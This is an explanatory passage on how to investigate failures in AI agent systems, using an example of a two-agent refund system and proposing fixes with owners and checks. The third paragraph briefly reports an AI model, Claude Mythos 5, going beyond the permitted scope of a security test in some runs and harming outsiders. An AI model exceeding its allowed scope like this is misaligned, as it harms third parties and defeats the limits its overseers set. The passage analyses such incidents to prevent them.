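Sometimes an investigator can't rerun a failure, or can't do so without putting people at risk. They can still write down the rival explanations and what each predicts about evidence nobody has looked at yet. In the refund case, if the second agent was too weak, its mistakes should be most common on complicated orders. If the agents lost information at the handover, the mistakes should be concentrated among customers with earlier refunds, even if their orders were simple.

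The investigator then has to look at cases that went well. Suppose the shop kept records of all 200 refunds, and the earlier refund was missing from the handover message in 27 of the 30 wrong ones. If it was also missing in 153 of the 170 correct ones, the share is 90 per cent in both groups and the likelihood ratio is 1, so the omission does not help explain which refunds went wrong. If it was missing in only 17 of the correct ones, the ratio is 9, and the investigator has good reason to look harder at the handover. Whoever reads the messages should not know which refunds were wrong.

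For some AI incidents, investigators already have runs without the failure to use for comparison. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the permitted scope of a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. If those conditions were the same in all 43 runs, they can't explain why 9 went wrong and 34 did not. To explain the difference, an investigator would have to compare what the model encountered in the two groups.

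But the institute did not need that explanation to act. The harm to outsiders would not have happened without internet access, which the institute controlled and has since stopped allowing by default in such tests. An investigator who can't establish the full explanation should look for changes like this one, which would help whichever explanation is right.

Each change also needs an owner with the authority to make it, and a result that someone else can check. The list for the refunds might look like this.

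| Change | Owner | What to check after a month |
|---|---|---|
| **Include earlier refunds in every handover message** | The developer who maintains the message format | The share of messages that include them |
| **Require both agents to confirm the amount** | The developer responsible for the payment agent | Wrong refunds, and correct refunds delayed |
| **Send large refunds to a person** | The finance manager | The size of the largest wrong refund |
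| **Keep full records of every run** | The operations manager | Whether someone can replay a randomly chosen case |

The third change limits the damage even if the investigator has misunderstood the cause, and the fourth makes the next investigation easier. If the shop can't test the confirmation step on old cases, it can first introduce the step for a randomly chosen half of its customers. If the step cuts wrong refunds from 15 to 3 per cent, about 90 refunds in each half would give the shop an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
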